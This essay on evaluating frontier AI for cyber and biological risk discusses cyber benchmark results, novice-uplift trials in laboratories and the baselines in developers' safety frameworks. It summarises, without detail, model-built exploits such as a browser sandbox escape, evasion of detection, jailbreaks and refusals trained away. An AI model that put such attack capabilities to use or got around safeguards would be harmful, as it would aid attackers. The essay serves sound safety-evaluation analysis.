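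The newer test also separates the models better. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on the old flaws and 5.5% on the recent ones, or 11.5% with looser limits on run length. Astra scored less than a third higher than Sol on the old flaws, but at least three times as high on the recent ones.

Neither score measures how well a model finds unreported flaws, because both tests identify the flaw in advance. Astra did find two unreported flaws during the newer test and used them in its attacks. This shows that a model can find new flaws, but not how often one would succeed if finding them were the task.

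### Real systems without planted flaws

Models can score very differently on planted and genuine flaws. In Booz Allen's tests of models without a scaffold, every model scored close to the maximum on a flaw the testers had planted. Constantin reports that all nine leading models scored zero on a genuine, previously unseen flaw in a large software library. One genuine flaw is a small sample, but a benchmark made only of planted flaws would have missed this weakness.

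Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a larger attempt to test models on real systems, including phones, routers and databases. Each challenge sets a goal, such as reading a protected file. To succeed, the model must obtain a hidden value that it can get only by reaching that goal. Irregular does not plant flaws or suggest a route. It records partial progress separately and distinguishes challenges with known flaws from those that require finding new ones.

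GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), compared with 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular predicts each challenge's difficulty before any model attempts it.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the predictions are only a rough guide. The improvement between the two models is clearer because both were tested on the same version of the benchmark.

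Irregular concludes that Astra could threaten real systems but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". In one of its successes, Astra used a new flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine to run code, but the test had disabled the browser's sandbox, which normally isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. An attacker targeting an ordinary browser would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

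OpenAI's own experts obtained a stronger result. OpenAI reports that in their assessments, Astra built a complete attack that, when a hardened browser opened a file, escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. This is compatible with Irregular's finding because it shows that such an attack is possible, whereas Irregular measured how often Astra succeeded on a fixed set of challenges. If OpenAI's experts also guided the model, their result fits a skilled attacker who uses Astra as a tool, and Irregular's fits a model working alone.

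### Too easy or too narrow

Sceptics argue that such results exaggerate the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes the case against Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview, including that GPT-5.5 performs about as well on a range of cyber tests. That comparison casts doubt on how exceptional Mythos Preview was, but the two models could both be dangerous. A better objection is that the tests lack defenders. RAND considers tests on passive, vulnerable systems close to saturation and wants evaluations to include defenders who can detect and counter an attack, although such evaluations are much more complex and expensive.

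Irregular's evasion results support this objection. GPT-6 Astra more than doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on real systems and on long scenarios, but it scored 52% for avoiding detection, compared with Sol's 51%. Ranges without defenders may therefore exaggerate how quickly the danger to well-monitored companies is growing.

The opposite criticism is that a fixed set-up gives the model too few options. Zorz reports that, according to AISI, better scaffolds, larger budgets and human guidance could improve the results on Zero Energy. Real companies also have employees to deceive and forgotten old systems to exploit. The router error made Zero Energy easier than its designers intended, but real networks contain such errors too, and looking for them is part of attacking a network.

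AISI has some evidence that the skills carry over to real systems. One model, using less than £150 in tokens, found a five-step route by which an ordinary user of a real cloud system could reach other people's data. AISI reports that its engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the route. This is a single case, and finding a route on behalf of a system's owners is easier than using it unnoticed.

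For a company with a security team on duty at all hours, the objection about missing defenders is convincing, and the end-to-end scores are probably too high. Many smaller organisations have weaker protections than Zero Energy and nobody to respond at night, so the same scores may be too low for them, at least if the attacker can obtain a model without safeguards. Evaluators could make their results useful to both by recording when each run first triggers an alert. Readers could then work out how many attacks would have finished before a security team responded, whether it took an hour or a day.

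## Uplift: how much the model adds, and for whom

Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with a model and what similar people achieve without it. A model's success rate does not show how much more dangerous its users become, because a professional hacker might not need the model to break into a network, and a beginner in a biology laboratory might fail even with correct instructions. To measure uplift, researchers usually assign participants at random to two groups that attempt the same tasks in the same conditions, but only one group can use the model.

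### Four ways to express the difference

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this kind in a Massachusetts laboratory. One task was to keep a culture of human cells alive and growing. Of the participants who could use AI models, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those who had only the internet.

| Measure of uplift | Result in the cell task | When it matters most |
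|---|---|---|
| Difference in percentage points | 13.5 points | Many people try, and each success does harm |
| Ratio | 1.25 | Somebody already knows how often such attempts succeed |
| Time saved | About six days | The attacker has a deadline or wants to repeat the work |
| Highest level reached | Participants with models tended to get further | One person's best result is enough, or somebody else can finish the work |

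The difference in percentage points is the easiest measure to convert into harm, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the number of extra successes. The ratio has a maximum that depends on the task. Since 55.3% of people succeeded without a model, even a perfect model could not have raised the ratio above 1.81.

The six-day saving is an average in which participants who never succeeded are counted as working for the whole study, so part of it comes from the higher success rate. Saving time matters most for people who would succeed without the model. If a model halves the time a trained scientist needs, the success rate may not change, but the scientist can finish two projects in the time one used to take.

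### When success is rare

Suppose 0.1% of the people who attempt a harmful project succeed without a model and 0.5% succeed with one. This increase can sound alarming when reported as fivefold and negligible when reported as 0.4 percentage points. If 10,000 people try, the model leads to 40 more successes. If ten people try, probably none will succeed with or without the model. Neither the ratio nor the difference includes the number of people who would try, so that number has to come from the threat model.

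A trial could easily miss such a change. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 2,900 participants in each arm, and they would expect only about 3 successes without the model and 15 with it. Hong and colleagues had 76 participants in one arm and 77 in the other. A trial of that size would have a 63% chance of producing no successes in either arm.

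Researchers can detect uplift more easily by testing the steps of a project separately. If a project has five steps, and the model raises the chance of success at each from 25% to 34.5%, the chance of completing all five rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. A modest relative increase at each step can therefore produce a large one for the whole project, as long as failures at different steps are independent. Detecting the change at one step takes about 360 participants per arm.

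### What an average hides

Severe harm may come from the few people who get furthest, but trials usually compare averages. Suppose scores on a task follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and only the 0.13% of people who score above 80 could cause harm. A model that adds 5 points to everybody's score raises this share to 0.62%. A model that helps strong users and misleads weak ones, leaving the average at 50 but widening the standard deviation to 12, raises it by the same amount. A report that gave only averages would show a small gain for the first model and no uplift for the second.

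Publishing the whole distribution of scores helps, but a trial with 75 people per arm will rarely include anyone as able as the top one in a thousand. Researchers who worry about such people can recruit unusually able participants instead, but this changes the threat model.

### What the choice of participants assumes

Novices represent the many people who might have a motive but no training. Trained scientists represent a small number of capable actors, and teams represent organisations.

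Very different groups can produce the same number of extra successes. If 100 trained scientists attempt a project and the model raises their success rate from 10% to 50%, the increase is fivefold and adds 40 successes, as it did for the 10,000 people in the earlier example. But a trial with scientists would need only about 20 participants per arm to detect this increase. Trials of novices are therefore least informative when the threat comes from a huge number of people who nearly always fail.

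Novices may not gain the most from a model. They have more to learn, but Hong and colleagues point out that experts can ask precise questions and recognise a wrong answer. So a model might add more to an expert's ability than to a novice's, and a trial with only novices would not detect this.

"Novice" also covers a wide range of people. Participants in the Massachusetts trial had at most two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques, but 81% were undergraduates and half had a background in biological subjects. They probably knew more biology than a typical member of an extremist group.

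Studies of teams are rarer. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists nine public evaluations of how language models affect performance on harmful tasks, and gives the sample size in teams for only one. In that study, 15 teams planned biological attacks, and those with a model scored 0.94 times as high as those without. Because team members work together, the study has only 15 independent results.

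Volunteers also differ from attackers in ways that matching their backgrounds cannot remove. Hong and colleagues paid their participants by the hour and did not let them study at home or ask anyone for help, both of which a determined attacker could do. On the other hand, the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build without attracting attention.

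### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone, using harmless materials, on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus. One arm could use the internet but not AI tools. The other could use both the internet and the then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before they were randomly assigned to an arm. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions for reaching them, and participants could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which arm each sample came from.

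The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without them (6.6%) did so. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is hard to reconcile with a fivefold increase but does not rule out a doubling.

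Success rates were somewhat higher with models in four of the five tasks. The gain was clearest in cell culture among people who attended at least 35 sessions, where 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and completion rates were higher with models for 21 of them. Models seem to have helped people start tasks and get further in them, even though they did not help more people finish the whole sequence.

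After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model, which gave a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Hong and colleagues call this benefit modest, which is fair for a single task. If the same ratio applied to five independent steps, it would multiply to almost six for the whole project, but the interval would run from about 0.2 to more than 100. The trial is therefore not enough to tell whether a long project becomes much more likely to succeed.

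Participants with models averaged 23 prompts a day, but those who used the models more did no better in cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

### Novices at a computer

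*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on work that people can do entirely on a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered sets of difficult biology questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience worked on longer tasks, usually one each, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks.

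The table compares some of these results with those from the laboratory.

| Task | Without models | With models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written: virology questions | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points | 5.4 |
| Written: questions on human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points | 4.0 |
| Computer: a biology coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 points | 4.7 |
| Computer: a long virology task | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.9 |
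| Laboratory: cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.5 points | 1.25 |
| Laboratory: three central tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

Virology questions have the highest ratio, but the coding task has by far the largest difference in points, so the ranking depends on the measure. The long virology task was the only computer task where the models added nothing. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they had given both groups the most important scientific paper. An accidental omission from the instructions also makes that result less reliable.

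Zhang and colleagues' headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. This figure appears to be a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), since they give an odds-ratio interval with it. At an accuracy of 5%, the odds are 0.053, and multiplying them by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%. This matches the reported rise from about 5% to over 17%, which makes novices with models about three and a half times as accurate. The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of accuracies is larger when success is common. The same odds ratio would raise a success rate of 50% to 81%, which is only 1.6 times as high.

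The question sets depend on ten people, so they are weak evidence about novices in general. Some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts, so they resemble an attacker who is new to biology but good with AI.

The novices with models beat experts on the virology questions, where the experts scored 22.2%, and on the pathogen questions, where the experts scored 31.0%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. On a set of molecular biology questions, the experts scored 32.5% and the novices with models scored 25.3%.

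### What the model can do alone

The best model alone scored 49.2% on the same molecular biology questions, almost twice the score of the novices who had models to help them. Novices would have done better by copying that model's answers than by trying to improve on them. Zhang and colleagues also found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

Uplift and the model's own ability are therefore different quantities. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. They define the uplift ratio U as the performance of people with the model divided by that of people alone. They define a second ratio, synergy, as the performance of people with the model divided by that of people alone or the model alone, whichever is better. For the molecular biology questions, synergy was 25.3 / 49.2, or 0.51. On Humanity's Last Exam,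 novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%, so synergy was 1.3.

Users can do better than a model does alone by adding their own judgement, or worse by discarding its correct answers, so the model's score is not a reliable upper or lower limit on what they can achieve. As users learn when to trust a model, uplift could rise on some tasks even if the model doesn't change.

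### Why written and laboratory results diverge

Laboratory work needs skills that are hard to learn from text, such as keeping samples free of contamination or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. This would explain why participants valued videos so much. A mistake can also do more harm in a laboratory, where using the wrong material can waste days, than in a written test, where a wrong answer loses one mark. In one of the five laboratory tasks, models often recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models sent in their first orders sooner than the others but were no more likely to order the right materials.

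Participants may also have underused the models. Of those with access, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph can show a problem that a beginner can't describe. Hong and colleagues conclude that benchmarks may overestimate how useful models are to novices, and that their own trial may underestimate what more skilled users could achieve.

Another possible reason is that people could already learn some of the laboratory work well from the internet. People without models rarely found the answers to the virology questions, but more than half of them grew cells. This cannot be the whole explanation, because few people without models completed the three central tasks, and access to models did not raise that number.

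Written tests and the laboratory trial are relevant to different attackers. Suppose a project needs a sound plan and competent laboratory work, the two are independent, and a model raises the chance of a sound plan from 5% to 17%. For someone with a 6% chance of doing the laboratory work correctly, the chance of overall success rises from 0.3% to 1%. For someone with an 80% chance, it rises from 4% to 13.6%. Both chances of success grow by a factor of 3.4, but the skilled person gains 9.6 percentage points and the novice 0.7. Written tests are thus most relevant to people who already have practical skills, or to an organisation that can hire them, while the laboratory trial is more relevant to an untrained person working alone.

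Some newer tests come closer to laboratory work without human participants. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that benchmarks built on charts and images from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results.

### The case for making uplift the core measure

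Vaccaro and colleagues argue that uplift should become a core measure of AI safety. Benchmarks test a model without a user, and human raters judge a model's answers without trying to use them. Red-teamers try to provoke harmful answers and usually stop when they get one. None of these methods shows whether somebody could do more harm with the model than with a search engine. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all refer in their policies to how much a model helps people, but they measure it in ways that are hard to compare.

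This is a convincing argument about what to measure when the threat is a person misusing a model, but the ratio it favors is less convincing. Vaccaro and colleagues say that a ratio allows comparison across tasks with different scoring systems, but it also depends on how many easy marks a test includes. If people score 20 points without a model and 40 with it, U is 2. If the test also had a 20-point section that everybody got right, U would fall to 1.5, although the model would still add 20 points.

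They suggest planning trials to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, for example a fivefold increase. For the rare-success example, this would take about 4,900 participants per arm. A fivefold threshold also misses large changes where success is already fairly common, since a rise from 20% to 80% is only fourfold.

If some people succeed with the model and nobody succeeds without it, the ratio of the two success rates is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has made something newly possible, but in a small trial it could just as easily be luck. If nobody in a group of 76 succeeds without the model, the true success rate could still be almost 4%, yet a single success in the group with the model would trigger the highest level of alarm.

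Evaluators also have to use safe tasks in place of harmful ones. Vaccaro and colleagues propose rating tasks on features such as the expertise and time they require, and checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. In their worked example, they would accept a substitute task if the correlation is at least 0.25. That minimum accounts for only about 6% of the variation, which is very little evidence for a decision about severe harm.

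A practical objection is that trials are slow. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 two weeks before the trial ended, so most of the work relied on older models. By the time OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, the trial had been over for 15 months. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

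Vaccaro and colleagues anticipate this objection. They propose using past trials to work out how uplift changes with benchmark scores, then predicting a new model's uplift from its scores and running a new trial only if the prediction is worrying. There is little data for such predictions so far. Of the nine public evaluations they list, five give uplift ratios, nine in total and from several different tasks, and the other four give none. The gap between written and laboratory results also suggests that benchmark scores may be poor predictors of practical uplift. Still, repeating one trial with several generations of models would make the method more credible.

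A more basic objection is that some threats need no capable human. If the model itself is the threat, there is no user whose uplift to measure. GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy without human help, so a trial with novices on that network would mostly confirm what the model can do alone. A comparison with people is still useful for finding out who gains, since the model would help a beginner a great deal but perhaps only make a professional faster.

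### What the GPT-6.2 biology tests measure

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) divides its biology tests into those for the High level, those for the Critical level, and additional tests for information. OpenAI placed both GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol at High. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the results as slightly worse on the tests for High and slightly better on those for Critical.

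Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, picks out four evaluations that go beyond questions about known procedures.

| Evaluation | What happens | Actor it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Bio-Probe | The model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics | A researcher deciding what to test |
| EUREKA-Bench | The model develops new prediction methods in computational biology, with separate grades for accuracy and novelty | A researcher doing original work |
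| Laboratory automation, by Sequitur Research | The model plans and carries out weeks of simulated work on harmless organisms without further guidance | A model in an advanced, well-equipped laboratory |
| Expert red-teaming | Two pandemic scientists use a version without safeguards to look for ideas for new threats | Somebody without specialist knowledge at the start of a search |

Bio-Probe, EUREKA-Bench and the automation test measure the model alone. OpenAI could use Bio-Probe to measure uplift by asking researchers to predict the results of the same experiments with and without the model. If they predicted well without it, even an accurate model would add little. But Bio-Probe has only 21 results, so the trial would need many researchers and would still cover few experiments.

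OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for concerning uplift in the automation test. This is understandable, because a well-equipped laboratory probably already employs people who can do the work. A model that replaces ten skilled technicians would save such a laboratory money and reduce the number of people who know about a secret project. It would help a group much more if that group had bought the equipment but could not recruit anyone to use it.

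In the red-teaming, the scientists used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker without specialist knowledge, but they judged the answers as experts. A real novice might not recognise a dangerous idea, and an expert attacker would guide the model more carefully. The scientists concluded that the model struggled to combine known concepts into new threats. This is somewhat reassuring about an attacker who is only looking for ideas, but less so about a scientist who already has one and wants help developing it.

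Outside testers also focused on the model itself. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that the model scored about 61% on SecureBio's virology questions, compared with 21.6% for experts. The model's score is nearly three times as high, but this is not an uplift ratio, because nobody in the comparison used the model. A novice who copied the model's answers in a written test might come close to 61%, but the laboratory trial gives good reason to doubt that the novice's practical work would improve as much.

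The score also leaves out questions that the model refused to answer, so it overstates the help available to an ordinary user. In a separate SecureBio test of whether the model would help customers get around the safety checks on DNA orders, every version with the public product's safeguards refused all requests, while a version without safeguards scored 69.8%. The uplift for someone using the version without safeguards would depend on how well that person could do without the model, which SecureBio did not measure.

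## The baseline: compared with what

Uplift is a difference, so its size depends on what evaluators assume people would use without the model. A model that provides large uplift over a search engine may provide almost none over a rival's model that is already public.

Suppose 11% of novices complete a practice project with the help of a new model. The table lists six baselines that evaluators use, with an invented success rate for each.

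| Baseline | Question it answers | Attacker it assumes | Success at baseline | Gain from the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools: people work from memory | What does the model give somebody with no other help? | One who avoids searching, perhaps for fear of leaving traces | 1% | 10 points |
| Internet search: today's web without AI | Does the model add to what anyone can look up? | One who searches but has not used AI | 5% | 6 points |
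| Tools of a fixed past year | How far can people now get beyond that year's level? | One who can use no other recent AI | 4% | 7 points |
| The developer's previous model | What changes with this release? | An existing user who switches to the new model | 9% | 2 points |
| Rival models already public | What would change if the developer withheld the model? | One who looks for the best model available | 10% | 1 point |
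| Human experts working alone | Does a novice with the model match a specialist? | One who lacks expert knowledge | 30% | −19 points |

The same model can add ten points or one, depending on the baseline. Evaluators can defend more than one baseline, but a reader who sees only "small uplift" can't tell whether the model is weak or the baseline is strong.

The internet baseline has become harder to set up because search engines now answer many questions with AI. The Massachusetts laboratory trial, whose comparison group had the web but no AI tools, shows what AI as a whole added for novices in 2025, but not what another model would add for a novice who already uses one.

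### OpenAI's 2021 clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a baseline with a fixed date. A model reaches the High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". A novice here is anyone with a basic relevant technical background.

A 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT but still includes some AI, because OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3 and DeepMind had published AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. "Unlimited access" also makes the comparison group more capable than real novices in 2021, who would have met paywalls and expensive software. But the clause mentions only tools, so the baseline excludes any help a novice could have got from a virologist they knew.

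Because the baseline never moves, a model released in 2026 could reach the High level even if it were weaker than every rival. In the table, it would get credit for seven points rather than one. The fixed baseline seems strange for deciding whether to release that particular model, because withholding it would change very little. The clause makes more sense if every other developer guards its own models well, so that an attacker has no other recent AI to use.

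Nobody can run the comparison exactly as OpenAI words it. Evaluators could limit volunteers to web pages from before 2022 and block AI answers, but they couldn't remove what the volunteers have learned from AI since then. OpenAI's biology tests for GPT-6 Astra use an easier comparison, between the model and experts. For comparisons between models, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) names GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main baseline. OpenAI defines its High level by the tools of 2021, uses experts to decide which scores are worrying, and uses an earlier model to show progress. A model could beat the experts on a written test without helping novices much, or help novices a lot while barely improving on its predecessor.

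The definition depends on a difference that the tests don't measure, so OpenAI has to make a judgement. In *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI treats the product as High in biology while stating that it has no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help novices. This caution is reasonable when nobody has measured that difference.

Fixing the baseline year also doesn't specify how large the difference from that baseline must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review from outside the company, points out that the threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices (100 in a million) or all of them.

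OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under Californian and European law, repeats the clause for the second of three tiers of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. For the first tier, however, it uses publicly available information or search engines as the baseline and gives no year. A model could add little to a current search engine, which may itself use AI, and still add a lot to the tools of 2021. It would then fit the descriptions of both tiers.

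The clause may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework in September, when it placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

### Reference points at other developers

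Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* use other baselines, as do the frameworks from Amazon (February 2025) and Google DeepMind (September 2025).

| Developer and threat | Compared with | What moves the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, known biological and chemical weapons | Tools of 2021 | Nothing |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Not stated | Unclear |
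| Anthropic, novel weapons | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Nothing |
| Meta, all threats in its framework | Existing tools and resources without general-purpose AI | Better software, search and specialised AI |
| Amazon, weapons and cyberattacks | Other publicly available research and tools | Any public release, probably including rivals' models |
| Google DeepMind, weapons and cyberattacks | Not stated in the thresholds, which refer to additional expected harm | Unclear |

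The two-year gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's baseline dates matters because GPT-4 came out in March 2023. OpenAI counts any help from GPT-4 as uplift, while Anthropic counts it as part of the baseline. The practical effect is probably small, since Anthropic uses its date only for novel weapons, and GPT-4 could not replace a leading weapons scientist. GPT-4's help might matter more for known weapons, but Anthropic's threshold for those refers to models that "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, without stating what these people would have used otherwise.

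Meta often defines its baseline in terms of cost and time. In one of its cyber scenarios, a model finds and exploits flaws that would take human expert teams at least a month to find, for much less money or time than would be feasible without frontier AI. Suppose the experts would cost $45,000, Meta's model does the work for $5,000, and a rival's public model does it for $4,000. Meta's model costs one-ninth as much as the experts, who are the baseline, but it saves nothing compared with the rival's model.

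Amazon's wording gives the opposite result in this example, because a rival's model is a publicly available tool. Amazon's baseline rises each time another company releases a better model, so a model that would have crossed the threshold in 2025 might not cross it a year later, even with the same test scores. A developer that wants a threshold to mean the same thing over time has to name a date, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, or leave AI out of the comparison, as Meta does.

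Even Meta considers alternatives when it defines its critical level. A model can reach that level by "uniquely" enabling a threat scenario when Meta can't reduce the risk in the planned release. Read literally, "uniquely" no longer applies once a second model can enable the same scenario. Meta also tests a "reference class" of comparable models, its own and other companies', and publishes the results for context.

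### Eight small steps

A developer that compares each model only with the one before can miss a large increase that builds up over several releases. Suppose it orders a full review whenever a release scores more than 25% above its predecessor on some measure of harmful help. Eight releases follow, each 10% above the last. None triggers a review, but the eighth is at 2.14 times the starting level (1.1⁸). If the developer had compared every release with the starting level, the third would have triggered a review, at 33% above it. If each release had been exactly 25% above the last, there would still have been no review under the original rule, and the eighth would be at almost six times the starting level.

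The result also depends on the release schedule. A single release with a 50% improvement would trigger the review, but two successive releases with improvements of about 22.5% each would not, even though the total improvement is the same. This can happen without any developer intending it. OpenAI cites more frequent releases as one of its reasons for updating its framework in 2025.

Small steps are harder to measure. If 10% of novices succeed at the start and each release raises the success rate by a tenth, the first release brings it to 11%. A trial would need nearly 15,000 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. Detecting the total rise after eight releases, to 21.4%, would take about 155 people per arm. A developer that runs a modest trial of each release against the previous one could therefore find no significant uplift eight times in a row, while the success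 rate more than doubles.

The main thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic don't drift in this way because they are fixed, so a series of small steps will eventually reach them. Predecessors matter more in the rules about which models need new scrutiny. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that the company fine-tunes or distils from one below the High level ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have increased significantly. At Meta, a modified model keeps the original's risk rating if the modification is "non-material", although many such modifications could add up to a material one.

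Both companies partly address this by comparing a new model with the last one they reported on, not the last one they released. Meta publishes a new report when, among other triggers, an update uses substantially more computing than the last version with a published report. OpenAI considers whether a model's capabilities have materially changed since its report was last updated. In the example, this kind of rule would trigger reviews at the third and sixth releases. Reviewers still have to measure how far each model is from a fixed level. If they check only whether it is much worse than the last one reviewed, the drift continues in longer steps.

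### The case for marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument for a moving baseline. It defines the marginal risk of an open-weight model as the risk the model adds to that of existing technology, such as search engines and closed models. If a novice can find the same instructions in a textbook, restricting the model prevents no attacks and deprives everybody else of its benefits. The paper asks analysts to describe the threat, the risk that exists without the model and the defences already in place before looking for evidence of added risk. It found that most earlier studies did not make this comparison.

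This is a strong argument against treating every dangerous-sounding answer as a danger, but it depends on the alternative being equally useful to the same attacker. Two models can have the same benchmark score while one refuses most harmful requests and reports suspicious accounts, and the other runs on the attacker's own computer with its refusals trained away. The second is much more useful to an attacker, so a fair comparison has to include price, refusals and monitoring as well as ability.

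Small additions to risk can also add up across companies. Suppose ten developers offer equally capable models, and an attacker has an independent 5% chance of getting past each one's safeguards. Having all ten models on the market, rather than one, raises the attacker's chance of obtaining dangerous help from 5% to about 40%. The tenth developer can correctly state that its release added only about three percentage points, and none of the others added more than five, but the people who might be harmed are exposed to the combined risk. If one jailbreak works on all the models, the chances are not independent, and both the total and the last developer's contribution are lower.

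What counts as available also depends on other companies' decisions. A closed model can gain new safeguards or be withdrawn from the market, so an open-weight rival is a much more stable baseline. The comparison can also become circular. If two companies have equally capable models and each cites the other's as proof that its own adds nothing, neither will protect its model, although both would have done so if the baseline had been the tools available in 2021.

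Anthropic starts from the total risk and reaches a different conclusion. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable absolute level, whatever its competitors did. In 2026 it separated the measures it will take regardless of others from the more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that society faces the combined risk from all developers. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the others would set the pace of development, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen, but it wants to prepare for it.

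The dispute is partly about who is deciding. Marginal risk is the right measure for a company deciding whether to release a model, as long as its competitors will behave the same way whatever it does. Total risk is the better measure for a government that can bind all the companies, because its rules could stop all ten developers in the example from adding their few points. Companies also watch each other, which weakens the assumption that competitors' behaviour is fixed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* raises the concern that others will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, though it also says honesty about constraints is better than promises a company will not keep.

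### When a rival releases first

OpenAI decides whether a model is High in biology by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. It considers other companies' models only later, when it decides which safeguards are enough. Its Safety Advisory Group then considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, along with any public evidence of how those companies protect them.

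A separate clause covers a rival that releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it:

1. judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
2. publicly acknowledges the adjustment, and
3. keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

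The first condition is a test of marginal risk. It fits an attacker who compares models and picks the least protected one, since stricter safeguards at OpenAI would only send that person elsewhere. It is less suited to someone who already has a ChatGPT account and would not bother to download and run an unfamiliar model. If many potential attackers are like that, weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add to the risk even if an unprotected rival model were available. OpenAI would need evidence about how readily attackers switch models, which capability tests do not provide.

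The third condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. It stops two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other, but they could still end up near the bottom. If every careful developer adopted the same clause, a release by one careless developer could let all of them lower their protections to just above its level.

The outside reviewer of the framework welcomes the clause, especially the promise to stay ahead of the rival and share the evidence. The reviewer does not trust OpenAI to keep that promise, but thinks making it publicly is better than not making it. The clause could also make it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. That is an advantage over a rule with no exceptions, which a company under pressure might break quietly.

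### Beating an expert and helping a novice

Human experts are the most common baseline in published biology results. The best-known example is the Virology Capabilities Test (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025), on which GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78%. The test uses questions chosen to be hard to answer by searching. Virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions matched to their own specialities.

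Beating the experts on this test shows uplift only if we assume that expert advice is what the attacker lacks and that the attacker can follow it.

Suppose 100 novices attempt a project. Five succeed without help, 20 fail only because they lack good advice at one critical point, and 75 fail for other reasons, such as contaminated samples or the wrong equipment. A perfect adviser would raise successes from 5 to 25. A model that gives the right advice 55% of the time would raise them to 16. Suppose instead that the 100 people are trained technicians, of whom five succeed without help, 80 fail only for lack of advice and 15 fail for other reasons. The same model would raise their successes from 5 to 49. Its test score is the same in both cases, but it adds four times as many successes among the technicians. The Massachusetts trial suggests that real beginners are closer to the first group.

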